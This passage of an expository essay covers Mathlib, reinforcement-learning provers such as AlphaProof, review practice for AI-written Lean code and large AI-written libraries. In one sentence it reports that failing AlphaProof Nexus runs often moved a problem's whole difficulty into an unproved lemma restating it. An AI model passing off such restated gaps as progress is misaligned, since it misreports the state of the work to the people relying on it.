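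Let T be the set of theorems in a library, L(T) the number of bits needed to write them down, and D(T, k) the set of statements that follow from T in at most k steps. Bengio and Malkin want D(T, k) to be large and L(T) to be small, but they give no formula for trading one off against the other. A new theorem is useful if it brings many more statements within k steps and adds few bits. By this standard, Mathlib's lemma about left and right inverses is a good one, since it covers every monoid. A separate copy for 3-by-3 matrices would lengthen the library and bring almost no new statements within k steps. Joining a hundred theorems with "and" wouldn't help either, because the result is as long as the hundred combined.

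No computer can calculate this measure directly, so Bengio and Malkin look for substitutes. They suggest that it may be enough to consider how, and how often, later proofs use a theorem. But naive counts can mislead, since Lean's basic machinery ranked highest when Li and colleagues counted links in Mathlib.

Surprise is another candidate. If a model assigns a statement probability P before seeing a proof, then learning that it is provable conveys −log₂ P bits of information, which is 1 bit if P is 1/2 and about 10 bits if P is 1/1,000. Before there is a proof, the model can only calculate the expected surprise, which is greatest for statements with P near 1/2. Bengio and Malkin compare this to guessing a number between 1 and 1,000 by asking whether it is higher or lower than some value. Ten questions are enough if each halves the range, but asking about random values would take hundreds.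 Similarly, a system that chooses its own conjectures could learn faster than one that works on arbitrary ones.

Bengio and Malkin also explain that a model that only imitates human proofs can learn nothing from a theorem that comes without a proof, such as an exercise left to the reader, whereas reinforcement learning can make use of it. They point out that Google DeepMind's AlphaGo eventually learned to play Go entirely from games against itself. But because human mathematicians gain so much from studying existing proofs, Bengio and Malkin suggest first training a system on a library such as Mathlib, then letting it explore.

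### One round of training

Mathlib's definitions make it possible to state problems in Lean, and its proofs give a model examples to imitate. Its lemmas make many new proofs short enough to find. Suppose a model picks a suitable tactic half the time at every step. On average, it will complete a two-step proof in one attempt out of four, but a ten-step proof in only one out of 1,024. A lemma that replaces eight of the ten steps with a single citation leaves three steps, which the model will complete in one attempt out of eight.

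In an invented example of one round, a model already trained on Mathlib gets 1,000 formal statements without proofs and makes ten attempts at each. Each attempt receives the usual reward of 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't.

| Statements | Number | Accepted attempts per statement | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for the model | 200 | 9 of 10 | 1,800 |
| Barely within reach | 100 | 2 of 10 | 200 |
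| Out of reach | 700 | 0 of 10 | 0 |

Lean accepts 2,000 of the 10,000 attempts, so the average reward is 0.2. The developers keep the shortest accepted proof of each of the 300 solved statements. If these proofs average 12 steps, they yield 3,600 training examples, each pairing a situation in a proof with a tactic that worked there. The developers add 400 examples from Mathlib to keep the model from drifting too far from ordinary Lean, then train it on all 4,000.

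In the next round, the model might succeed in 5 attempts out of 10 on the statements it could barely prove before. It might also use tricks learned from the new examples to prove 50 of the 700 unsolved statements, which would bring the number solved to 350. The developers can then replace the easy statements with harder ones. Some of the remaining 650 may be false, so it is also worth having the model try to disprove them.

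### Why imitation has a limit

A model trained only by imitation learns to give high probability to the steps people took. If it learned this perfectly, it would write proofs the way people do and overlook what they overlook. It could still combine familiar steps in new ways, but with imitation alone it can't find out which new combinations work or learn from the ones that do.

If the model has an even chance of choosing a suitable tactic at each step of the earlier ten-step proof, 1,000 attempts have a 62% chance of producing at least one correct proof. Lean can identify a correct proof, and the model can then train on it. If this raises the chance of a suitable step from 50% to 60%, the next attempt at a similar proof has a 1 in 165 chance of success instead of 1 in 1,024. Lean can also test individual tactics, so a search can drop a bad step immediately and continue from the last good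 position. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes this as a division of labour in which the neural network guides the search and the checker ensures that the result is valid.

A search can go beyond the proofs people have written, but it mostly tries steps to which the model already assigns some probability. If a proof needs an idea that the model would propose once in a trillion attempts, the search will probably never find it unless easier problems lead up to it.

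### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is the best-documented system built on this argument. Its *Nature* paper, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), presents Lean's checking as the reason to trust an AI system even "beyond the boundaries of existing human proofs and training data".

AlphaProof's neural network has 3 billion parameters. It first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and then on about 300,000 examples from Mathlib. Each example consists of a proof state, which lists the current assumptions and what remains to be proved, and the tactic a person used there. Training on Mathlib took about 10 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day), while the reinforcement learning that followed took about 80,000.

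The researchers needed far more problems than people had written in Lean. Experts translated about 2,500 by hand, and the team used these to train a version of Google's Gemini model to translate more. To improve the translator, they had it translate problems that already had a trusted Lean version, and kept a translation only if AlphaProof could prove it equivalent to the trusted one. The translator turned about 1 million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each problem. This took another 100,000 TPU-days.

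On a test set of 50 Olympiad problems, a single translation attempt was correct 60% of the time overall, 81% in algebra and 33% in combinatorics. The errors did little harm to training, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

This is the direct translation that Szegedy had thought unlikely to work. In 2023, *Towards Autoformalization of Mathematics and Code Correctness* still reported that it was feasible only "over very restricted domains". Language models then improved, and Hubert and colleagues also chose favourable material, since a competition problem usually contains everything needed to understand it. The equivalence check dealt with Szegedy's worry that mistranslations would corrupt the translator. AlphaProof's results don't show whether the method would work on research papers, which depend on definitions given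 elsewhere.

#### Search

Given a proof state, the network proposes tactics, six at a time, and estimates how many more steps the proof will need. Lean runs each tactic. AlphaProof discards those that fail, merges those that lead to the same state, and adds the rest to a tree of possible proofs. To decide which branch to explore next, it picks the tactic a in state s with the highest score:

```
score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c(s) · π(a|s)^(1/τ) · √(total visits to s) / (visits to a + 1)
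```

Q measures how promising the tactic looks. If AlphaProof's estimate is T more steps, then Q is 0.99 to the power T − 1, which is 1 when one step remains, 0.90 for 11 steps and 0.37 for 101. The rest of the formula favours tactics the search has tried less often. π(a|s) is the probability the network gave to the tactic, and c(s) grows slowly as the search revisits the state. According to the supplement to Hubert and colleagues' paper, τ is 200, which almost cancels the differences in π. Probabilities of 1% and 90% become 0.977 and 0.999. The network's probabilities therefore matter mainly in determining which tactics enter the tree.

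A tactic can split a goal into several, as when the goal is "P and Q". AlphaProof then has to prove every part, and it works on whichever looks hardest. Its reward is −1 for each tactic, rather than a simple 1 or 0, and for a split goal only the longest branch counts. Branches of 3 and 8 tactics give −8, while branches of 5 and 6 give −6, so the reward favors dividing problems evenly. Still, only proofs and disproofs that Lean accepts enter the training data.

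One of AlphaProof's published proofs shows what the library contributes. The problem, from the 2020 Olympiad, is to prove that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)·aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ < 1 for real numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 whose sum is 1. AlphaProof first cited Mathlib's inequality between weighted geometric and arithmetic means, which gives aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ ≤ a² + b² + c² + d². It then called `nlinarith`, a tactic that proves inequalities by multiplying and adding known ones, with a few hints. If Mathlib had lacked the inequality of means, AlphaProof would have had to prove it first.

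#### Practice

A program called the matchmaker assigns problems to AlphaProof, and sets the goal as a proof half the time and a disproof the other half. It gives full priority to problems that are new or that AlphaProof solves only sometimes. Problems that AlphaProof keeps failing get a tenth of that priority, and problems it has proved 12 times in a row get a thousandth. The limit for an attempt starts at 250 search steps and grows by 17% for each recent failure, up to 16,000.

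AlphaProof trained on a store of 60 million examples from its own proofs, about 200 times as many as Mathlib had supplied. Even so, the researchers drew 10% of every training batch from Mathlib until the end of training.

During this training, AlphaProof got steadily better at competition problems it had never seen, and it needed less search to solve them. The final version solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with 300 search steps, which earlier versions couldn't match with far more. Because training started from the model that had only imitated Mathlib, this is good evidence that a checker can take a model beyond its examples. It is weaker evidence that AI can go beyond human mathematics, because people had already solved all the test problems.

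#### Variants of a hard problem

When search fails, AlphaProof can train on the problem. Gemini writes variants of it, such as special cases, generalisations, possible lemmas and analogous problems. It then writes variants of the more promising ones, for up to 15 rounds, which produces hundreds of thousands of Lean statements related to a single target. A copy of AlphaProof goes through the same reinforcement learning as before, but only on the target and its variants. The copy can learn from proving the easier variants while it still can't prove the target, and it picks up methods that suit the problem.

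The table gives the success rates that Hubert and colleagues report on past Olympiad problems, excluding geometry, and on problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

| Average computing time per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

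Training on variants clearly helped, but it also used 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as the longer search, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the method. The gains were also uneven. With the most computing, AlphaProof solved 76% of the Olympiad problems in number theory and 20% of those in combinatorics.

Google DeepMind (2024) announced AlphaProof after the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems after two to three days of training on variants of each. These included the competition's hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together the two systems scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. According to the timeline in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026),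 AI reached the gold standard in July 2025.

### How far the comparison with AlphaZero goes

AlphaProof is modelled on AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. Both have a network that suggests moves and judges positions, a tree search that looks ahead, and exact rules that determine whether an attempt has succeeded. AlphaZero went beyond human play because it learned from the results of games under those rules, rather than from expert games, which reflect human preferences. Lean's rules likewise accept any valid proof, whatever its style.

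Every game of chess starts from the same position, and self-play can reach all the others from there. Mathematics has no such starting position, which is why AlphaProof's developers had to produce 80 million statements for training. There are infinitely many possible statements, and almost all are worthless. The possible moves in a proof are also unlimited, because a tactic can contain any formula. A chess program can list every legal move, but AlphaProof can only sample a few tactics, which may not include a good one.

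AlphaZero's opponent was always as strong as AlphaZero itself, so the games stayed challenging as it improved. Theorems don't get harder as the prover improves, so AlphaProof's developers had to design the matchmaker and the variants to keep the problems challenging. But the lack of an opponent also makes the search simpler, because AlphaProof never has to commit to a move and can keep the whole search tree until it finds a proof.

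The comparison with Go is weakest on what to prove. The goal in Go is to win, but Lean accepts trivial theorems as readily as deep ones. AlphaProof's matchmaker ranks problems by "interestingness", but this only measures whether AlphaProof solves them some of the time. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that competition problems use a fixed stock of concepts, while research keeps adding new ones, and they call mathematical taste an open question. Bengio and Malkin try to address this with a compression measure, but AlphaProof doesn't use it.

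AlphaZero learned without human games, but AlphaProof began with Mathlib's proofs, kept training on them and used Mathlib's lemmas throughout. Its success therefore doesn't show that an AI system could have managed without a library written by people.

### Restatements since AlphaProof

In April 2025 David Silver, one of AlphaProof's authors, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, applied the argument to AI in general. Crouse (2025), in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, quotes them as writing that in mathematics, coding and science, what models can extract from human data "is rapidly approaching a limit". AlphaProof was their example of a system that gets past the limit by learning from its own attempts. Szegedy has also kept to the earlier position. TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy*, an interview from Szegedy's time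 at the company Morph Labs, presents autoformalisation as the source of verified data for training models that surpass human scientists in specialised fields.

General-purpose models have since taken over much of what AlphaProof's special training did. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system in which Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a proof, Lean returns error messages and the model revises. After a failed session, the model leaves notes in the file for the next one. The model's weights don't change. The researchers tested this simple loop on nine open problems that a more elaborate version had solved. It solved all nine, though at greater cost on the hardest. AlphaProof's tree search alone solved none of them, and the loop with smaller Gemini models also solved none. Finding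 the proofs therefore depended on a strong general model that could use Lean's feedback, and training on Lean proofs alone wasn't enough.

Tsoukalas and colleagues also found a weakness in the reward. Lean's feedback is "inherently binary", so a proof with one small gap scores no better than nonsense. The elaborate version therefore uses another language model to rank unfinished proofs by how plausible, clear and novel they are. These rankings can be wrong, but they only guide the search, and the final proof must still pass Lean's check. When the system failed, it had often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into a single unproved lemma that restated the problem.

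Others make the same case for building more libraries. Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *CSLib*, say Mathlib has been critical to training AI for mathematics. They are building a similar library for computer science, and imagine AI tools that train on it, discover new algorithms and settle open claims. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, expect AI systems to check their reasoning in Lean as they work and discard what fails. They think this will require a library of unprecedented scale, and insist that it also be of good quality.

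### The premises of the argument

For a checked library to take AI beyond human proofs, four things have to be true:

1. The library covers enough mathematics to start from. AlphaProof couldn't attempt Olympiad geometry because Mathlib lacked the concepts to state many of the problems, and Tsoukalas and colleagues report that their successes were concentrated in fields where Mathlib is mature.
2. Acceptance by Lean is a sound test of success. A mistranslated problem is harmless as practice, but if the problem is one that people want solved, a valid proof of the wrong statement is worth little.
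3. Search under this test reaches results that people had not reached. AlphaProof's competition problems couldn't establish this, and the evidence has to come from open problems, some of which AI systems have since solved.
4. People and AI systems can add the new results to the library and build on them. AlphaProof's proofs became training data, which improved the model but gave later proofs no new lemmas to cite or definitions to use. A system that only solves problems in this way never extends the stock of concepts it started with.

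## The case for a library curated by people

Mathlib's maintainers have always required more of code than valid proofs. The slogan on Mathlib's page about its values is "Zero sorrys is a starting point, not an end point", where `sorry` is the word that stands in for a missing proof in Lean. In October 2026 Avigad and six other prominent members of the Lean community, including Buzzard, Commelin and Kim Morrison, applied a similar standard to AI. They want AI systems to help formalise almost all of mathematics, but they are "deeply concerned" by calls to do it as quickly as possible. Asher (2026) had made such a call less than three weeks earlier in *Formalize everything, now!*, arguing that autoformalisation now works at scale.

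### What a formalisation is worth

Avigad and colleagues observe that formal code isn't worth much if nobody uses it. A formal proof can remove doubt about a theorem, but nobody seriously doubted Fermat's Last Theorem before Anthropic's Lean proof appeared, so any value in that code has to come from something else. They think the code probably has little value. Buzzard, who is formalising a more modern proof, praised Anthropic's result and continued with his own.

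Mathematicians want formalisations to help them do more mathematics. Someone who writes a proof in Lean by hand may notice that the theorem holds more generally, or that a slightly different definition would be easier to work with. Others can then use the improved version in their own fields. Thirteen million lines of code that nobody reads offer few chances for such improvements. A team formalising results on sphere packing found it easier to discard AI-generated code and start again, with plenty of help from AI, than to clean the code up.

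A new proof that people can't follow is a harder case. OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can blow up in finite time came with a Lean version. Avigad and colleagues accept that the Lean version played a key part in establishing the result, since most of the written proof is incomprehensible. They still call it a mixed blessing, partly because of worries that focusing only on correctness discourages the understanding that the prize for this problem was meant to encourage.

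They go further and argue that a bad formalisation of known results is worse than none. They warn that it could waste millions of dollars, discourage good research and disrupt the habits that research depends on, and that the field might never recover from a large failure. Their own examples give this forecast limited support, because Buzzard and the sphere-packing team both continued after the AI-written proofs appeared. The claim is more convincing for definitions in a shared library. If thousands of theorems depend on an awkward definition, anyone who replaces it has to repair them all, whereas someone starting from nothing can choose a good one.

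Code that isn't good enough for people to import may still be useful for training a model. AlphaProof learned from its own proofs, whether or not a mathematician would have wanted to read them.

### A plan for most of mathematics

According to Alonso (2026), Avigad and colleagues estimate in *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right* that people could formalise most of mathematics within three years, perhaps sooner. They set out ten principles adapted from Mathlib's own. Under these principles, new projects should build on libraries that people manage, Mathlib in particular, and shouldn't duplicate what is already there. Project authors should publish their code freely, review additions in public, link them to the existing literature and keep up with every new version of Lean and Mathlib. The standards apply from the start, because Avigad and colleagues consider it counterproductive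 to accept bad code and fix it later.

The seven also support libraries that AI systems write. Besides contributions to Mathlib, they ask for resources for Tau Ceti, which AI systems write under human direction, and for Formal Frontier, whose AI agents turn mathematical texts into formal libraries and had published 41 such libraries by October 2026. They would also like a non-profit platform that leaves mathematicians in control of the tools. They praise some of the AI companies' own work, such as OpenAI's on the unit distance conjecture and Anthropic's on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, because other mathematicians built on it.

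The seven speak only for themselves. Some of their closest colleagues strongly oppose large-scale formalisation with AI, while Asher and others want to go faster. Mathematicians outside the Lean community are just as divided. In Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), Buzzard is "extremely excited" about the future of the field but finds many colleagues upset. He compares their reactions to denial, anger, bargaining and depression, the first four stages in a well-known model of grief.

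### One pull request from submission to merge

Avigad and colleagues base the standards they want for other libraries on how people contribute to Mathlib. A contributor opens a pull request, a proposed change to a shared code library, and other people review it before a maintainer accepts it.

Mathlib's *Pull Request Review Guide* includes a real lemma from the library under a deliberately bad name. Suppose a newcomer submits it under that name and, to add a second fault, states it only for rings:

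```
theorem inv_is_unit_times_self_eq_1 {R : Type*} [Ring R] {a : R}
    (h : IsUnit a) : ↑(IsUnit.unit h)⁻¹ * a = 1
```

`IsUnit a` means that `a` has a multiplicative inverse, and by the lemma, this inverse times `a` is 1. Mathlib stores an invertible element together with its inverse, and the arrow `↑` extracts the element itself.

First, a server builds the library with the change included. The build fails if the new lemma breaks a proof anywhere in Mathlib, and other checks look for `sorry` and extra axioms. Programs called linters then look for code that works but is likely to cause trouble. Baanen and colleagues counted 53 of them in August 2025, including those that come with Lean's other libraries. Many enforce details of style, such as line length, so that reviewers don't have to. Others are closer to mathematics, such as one that flags any hypothesis a proof doesn't use, which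 can reveal that a theorem is more general than its author realised. A prototype flags subtraction of natural numbers, which in Lean stops at 0, so 3 − 5 = 0.

For each pull request to Mathlib, a script posts a summary for reviewers, including any renamed lemmas and any files that now import more than before. If the build succeeds, the pull request joins the review queue, and someone normally looks at it within a few weeks.

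The reviewer would probably ask for three changes to this lemma:

- **A new name.** In Mathlib the lemma is called `IsUnit.inv_val_mul`. Contributors write `mul` rather than `times`, and the name is clear enough without the 1. The prefix allows the short form `h.inv_val_mul`.
- **A weaker assumption.** The proof needs only multiplication, so the lemma should be about monoids. It then also covers, for example, functions from a set to itself, with composition as the multiplication.
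- **A different place.** A lemma about monoids belongs in an earlier file than one about rings. The command `#find_home` suggests where to put it.

The reviewer might also run the tactic `exact?` to check that Mathlib doesn't already have the lemma. While the newcomer makes the changes, the pull request carries the label "awaiting-author", and it returns to the queue when the newcomer removes the label.

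Anyone may review a pull request, but the community also appoints experienced contributors as official reviewers. A reviewer who is satisfied with a change comments "maintainer merge", which notifies the maintainers. Rothgang (2025), in *Scaling mathlib*, counted 49 official reviewers and reported that they had first approved 1,659 of 4,986 merged pull requests this way. A maintainer always makes the final decision. A bot called bors then tests the change against the latest version of the library and merges it if everything still compiles.

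Reviewers can improve proofs as well as names. In one case from the guide, a contributor wrote a ten-line proof, and the reviewer asked whether it could use an existing lemma, `Algebra.adjoin_le`. The new proof used the lemma and took three lines.

Mathlib's reviewers pay most attention to definitions, since Lean can check that a definition is well-formed but not that it is the one its author intended. They ask for lemmas about each new definition partly to test whether it matches that intent. One correct definition can also be much easier to use than another. For example, introductions to type theory often present lists of a fixed length n as a new kind of object, built up one entry at a time. Mathlib instead defines such a list as an ordinary list together with a proof that its length is n, so most facts about lists carry over.

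### Looking after old code

Once maintainers merge a pull request, they are responsible for its code indefinitely. Lean has a new release every month, and contributors constantly rename, move and generalise what is already in Mathlib, so code that nobody looks after soon stops compiling. Most of *Growing Mathlib*, by Baanen and colleagues, is about this maintenance.

Technical debt, a term Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992, is the extra work that results from leaving imperfect code in place. Mathlib took on a lot of it in the move from Lean 3 to Lean 4, when contributors ported about a million lines in ten months, or roughly a dozen files a day. To keep up this speed, they left a note wherever they had to use a workaround, and by the summer of 2023 there were well over 5,000 notes. Three people dealt with more than two thirds of them in early 2025, but about 1,500 remained that August. The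 community had written this code itself and knew it well. An AI-written library several times the size of Mathlib could contain far more workarounds, with nobody who remembers why they are there.

A script now posts a weekly report of known technical debt to the community's chat. Baanen and colleagues point out that this tempts people to fix only what the script counts. The community therefore keeps a second list of problems that are harder to measure, such as unwritten rules and folders whose contents no longer belong together.

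Changes to Mathlib also affect the downstream libraries that import it. When contributors rename a file, they leave the old one in place with a warning that shows users what to import instead, much as they do for renamed theorems. If updating took too much effort, downstream developers might fall so far behind that they could never contribute their results to Mathlib.

Some of the work involves redesigning Mathlib as a whole. A server measures how long each new version takes to build, and a bot reports any change of 5% or more. One redesign concerned maps such as homomorphisms, which people want to write like ordinary functions. Whenever Lean tried and failed to read something as a function, it used to search through every class of such maps and then through the classes for algebraic structures. Anne Baanen separated these searches, which made instance search 33% faster. Another change put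 instances into a simpler form in advance and halved the compilation time of many files.

This is good evidence that somebody has to take responsibility for a library as a whole, because a person who only wants to add a theorem has little reason to redesign everyone else's classes. It is weaker evidence that a human has to do it, since Baanen and colleagues already had prototype tools that replaced outdated names automatically, and AI systems could presumably do much more of the routine repair.

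### How far Mathlib solved Wiedijk's problem

Wiedijk had found no library that was both well organised and open to many contributors. In the passage that Buzzard (2020) quotes in *QED manifesto revisited*, Wiedijk conceded that Wikipedia's success suggests a library could be both. But Wiedijk thought hoping for a Wikipedia of formal mathematics was too much like hoping that other people would do the work, and would believe in it only "when I see it happening".

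By August 2026, 770 people had contributed to Mathlib, yet the library still has one official definition of each concept. Unlike on Wikipedia, a maintainer must approve each contribution before it appears. The Mizar library had already required review since 2006, but Mathlib's contributors spread the reviewing among more people and wrote programs to do the tedious parts.

Review has also been a way to find new contributors. Most of Mathlib's authors probably learned to write good Lean from comments on their pull requests, and these lessons are often worth more to a newcomer than the submitted code is to the library. Some newcomers later become reviewers.

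The solution covers only part of mathematics. Mathlib's contribution guide warns against thinking of the library's remit as "all of mathematics and related areas". If no maintainer knows a subject, nobody may be able to look after the code. The guide suggests that people working on such subjects, or people in a hurry, start a downstream library instead, as has been done for combinatorial games. Even well-organised downstream libraries can define the same concept in incompatible ways, which was the old problem with Coq.

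### The review queue

Most reviewers are volunteers with other jobs, and they can't keep up. In August 2024, Tan noted in *Number of open PRs* (2024) that the number of open pull requests had fallen below 1,000. Morrison called even this "an embarrassing disaster", with a smiley. Yaël Dillies replied that the review queue was only about 200 long. Many open pull requests are waiting for something other than a reviewer, such as changes by their authors or another pull request that must be merged first.

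Baanen and colleagues gave a total of about 1,500 a year later. The contribution guide put it at just under 2,000 in September 2025 and still gave that figure in June 2026. The Mathlib Initiative's *Roadmap*, which sets targets for September 2026, counts about 300 in the review backlog. The total therefore roughly doubled in a little over a year, while the number waiting for a reviewer rose by about half. The roadmap describes the review queue as the main constraint on Mathlib's growth and aims for a response within a week in 90% of review rounds.

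Volunteers have built a dashboard to make better use of their time. GitHub, where contributors submit changes as pull requests, shows when someone last updated each one, so a passing comment can make a neglected pull request look active. The dashboard instead shows the total time each has spent waiting for review. It also has separate lists for people with different roles. Maintainers with little time, for example, can see which pull requests need only their approval.

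AI probably accounts for some of the growth, but it is hard to say how much. In *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, thequantummilkman found no statistics on AI-written submissions over time, only maintainers' reports of more spam. Mathlib already had about 1,000 open pull requests in August 2024, well before general-purpose models became good at Lean.

### Mathlib's rules on AI-written code

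Under Mathlib's guide, contributors may use AI but should consider whether they really need it. They must name the tools in the pull request description and explain how they used them. They must also understand everything an AI system wrote and be able to vouch for all the code they submit. By June 2026, Mathlib had added an "LLM-generated" label for pull requests with a substantial amount of AI-written code.

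The disclosure rule grew out of Rothgang's *policy proposal* (2025). Rothgang wanted to know how people had written their code because AI systems and people make different mistakes. Violeta Hernández added that AI tools make decisions their users may not notice. Alfredo Moreira-Rosa thought disclosure irrelevant, since reviewers should judge the quality of the code and nobody asks whether a contributor got help from a friend. Niels Voss worried that people would lie about using AI if reviewers held it against them. This seems a real weakness, because the rule depends on honesty. Tao (2026), in *Disclosure of AI tools in PRs*, raised the same question for a separate project on the prime number theorem, and added that disclosure would let people separate human-written from AI-written code when they train future models.

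According to the contribution guide, AI-written code fell short of Mathlib's standards "by a large margin" as of March 2026. The guide therefore warns people who want to help without learning Lean that a pull request from them would take the maintainers more effort than it was worth. Many reviewers won't look at a pull request unless its author is human. They have more work than they can do, and they do it partly to teach.

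The judgment about quality may already be out of date, given how much Taylor's AI-written code improved during 2026. But better code wouldn't change the reviewers' other reason for refusing, which is that an AI system submitting a pull request isn't a newcomer who might one day become a reviewer.

### Whether people can keep up

Mathlib grew by about 600,000 lines between August 2025 and October 2026, or about 43,000 a month. Anthropic's system wrote 13 million lines in 11 days, which Mathlib's reviewers would need 25 years to get through at that rate. A well-written version would be much shorter, but it couldn't plausibly be short enough for reviewers to keep up. If Avigad and colleagues expect most of mathematics to be in Lean within three years, they can't also expect people to review every line as Mathlib's reviewers do now.

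They would keep most AI-written code out of Mathlib and ask people to manage that code more loosely. Morrison and Commelin have proposed a library called "merely true", which would have no human review. It would automatically accept any Lean file that compiles without `sorry` or new axioms, as long as the submitting account belongs to an identifiable person, laboratory or company. Whenever Mathlib moved to a new version of Lean, the library would drop the files that no longer compiled, in the hope that somebody's AI system would repair and restore them. thequantummilkman welcomes the absence of review, since reviewing would take people's time away from Mathlib, but fears that large parts of the library would regularly disappear. The organisers of Tau Ceti, a more ambitious project, want code that others can reuse, and they have AI systems review it.

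AI systems might also help with Mathlib's queue of pull requests. *MathlibPR* (2026) introduces a test, based on past pull requests, of whether language models can judge if one is ready to merge. To do this well, a model would have to do more than check proofs and formatting, because reviewers also decide whether a result is worth including.

Another possibility is to score the library's quality. thequantummilkman suggests a score that combines code length, the number of linter warnings and compile time, with a rule that the library accepts only changes that improve the score. But thequantummilkman expects that the library with the best score would be strange in unforeseen ways, and that people would have to keep adjusting the formula. The weekly report on technical debt has a milder version of the same problem.

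People could save the most time by leaving the proofs to Lean and reading only definitions and statements. The saving is huge for a single theorem like Fermat's Last Theorem, which takes a line or two to state and millions to prove. It is smaller for a library like Mathlib, where the typical proof is a couple of steps long and much of the work is choosing what to define and how generally to state each lemma.

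## The case for large libraries written by AI

Some researchers think that because human review is slow, people should build libraries that don't depend on it. AI systems produce mathematics faster than people can read it, and nobody can check the results in Lean without the definitions and theorems they build on, many of which Mathlib lacks. In *Lean Pool*, Ilin (2026) finds it concerning that strict review has kept Mathlib's growth linear. AI systems can now write the missing definitions and theorems, and these researchers think people should let them.

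The gap is widest in subjects that need many layers of definitions. Buzzard (2026) pointed out in *sloplib* that AI systems were solving Paul Erdős's problems in Lean but couldn't attempt the Langlands programme, a set of conjectures connecting number theory to other fields, because nobody could yet state its problems in Lean. *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, by the AI mathematics company Axiom, makes a similar point about algebraic geometry, where a new proof may rely on a long chain of earlier theorems. Axiom's formalisation of the Stacks Project, a standard reference work on the subject, came to about 16 million lines. Even if Mathlib's contributors could write it in a tenth of that length, it would take them about three years at their recent pace of 43,000 lines a month, if they did nothing else.

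### Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995, and Buzzard's project to formalise a more modern proof began in 2024. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Tianyi Peng, a researcher at the company, set out to see whether Claude could make some progress on the formalisation. Dozens of Claude agents, each a copy of the model that works in a loop and can run programs such as Lean, finished the entire proof in 11 days in August 2026. They proved about 30,300 theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,500, and generated about six billion tokens of output, or roughly 200,000 per theorem.

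According to the log of the run, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the goal, though they occasionally commented on priorities, for example "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". The agents also relied on a good deal of earlier human work, building on Mathlib, adapting 106 files from Buzzard's project and an earlier formalisation, and following Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's well-known exposition of Wiles's argument.

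In that argument, a counterexample to the theorem would produce an unusual elliptic curve, called the Frey curve. Wiles's method shows that the curve is modular, meaning it corresponds to a certain highly symmetric function. Theorems of Barry Mazur and Ken Ribet then lead to a function that can't exist.

The agents proved these deep theorems only in the special cases that the argument needs. Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard's post on the result, explains that the new argument works only for prime exponents of 17 or more, and that an earlier formalisation by other people covers the smaller ones. These special cases are enough for Fermat's Last Theorem, but the code doesn't include Mazur's theorem in general. Anthropic acknowledges that the code is not yet in a form Mathlib would accept.

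Buzzard compiled the code, which has over 13.4 million lines, and confirmed that it checks out. Compiling it on a machine with 96 processor cores took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib. The code has only about five times as many lines, so each line took nearly four times as long on average. Lean was slow to move between files even with 500 gigabytes of memory, and Buzzard found it easier to browse web pages that Anthropic had supplied.

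Anthropic did not announce what the run cost. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, the output alone would cost $150,000, and the large amount of text the agents had to read would add to that. Buzzard, who has a grant of £1 million over five years, wondered whether Anthropic had spent more. But his grant also pays for additions to Mathlib and a guide to the modern proof for human readers.

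### How the agents divided the work

The first attempts failed. The agents had some early success but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. These attempts produced about 7% of the final code, excluding boilerplate. The run succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng's group at Columbia University had designed for this kind of work.

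Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prove2Me* why it is hard for many agents to edit one ordinary Lean project. When an agent changes a file, Lean recompiles every file that depends on it, even if the change affects only a proof. Agents that edit the same files also interfere with one another, and in earlier projects all agents had to merge their work through a single queue.

Prove2Me avoids this by storing each statement separately from its proofs. Each statement has its own card, which holds the Lean code, the imports it needs and a description in ordinary language. Nobody can change a statement after submitting it. To prove a statement, an agent may import others from the platform, including unproved ones. Chen and colleagues call such a conditional proof a proof-sketch.

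Their running example is the Sensitivity Conjecture, which Hao Huang proved in 2019. Choose more than half of the corners of an n-dimensional cube. At least one chosen corner then shares edges with at least √n other chosen corners. On an ordinary cube, for instance, any five of the eight corners include one with at least two neighbours among the five, since √3 is about 1.7. The proof-sketch derives the conjecture from four other statements:

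```
Sensitivity Conjecture
  ⇐ huangMatrix_entry_abs          the matrix records which corners share an edge
  ⇐ huang_matrix_spectrum_sorted   half its eigenvalues are √n, the others −√n
  ⇐ cauchy_interlacing_sorted      how eigenvalues change when rows and columns go
  ⇐ max_degree_ge_lambda_max       some corner has at least as many neighbours
                                   as the largest eigenvalue
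```

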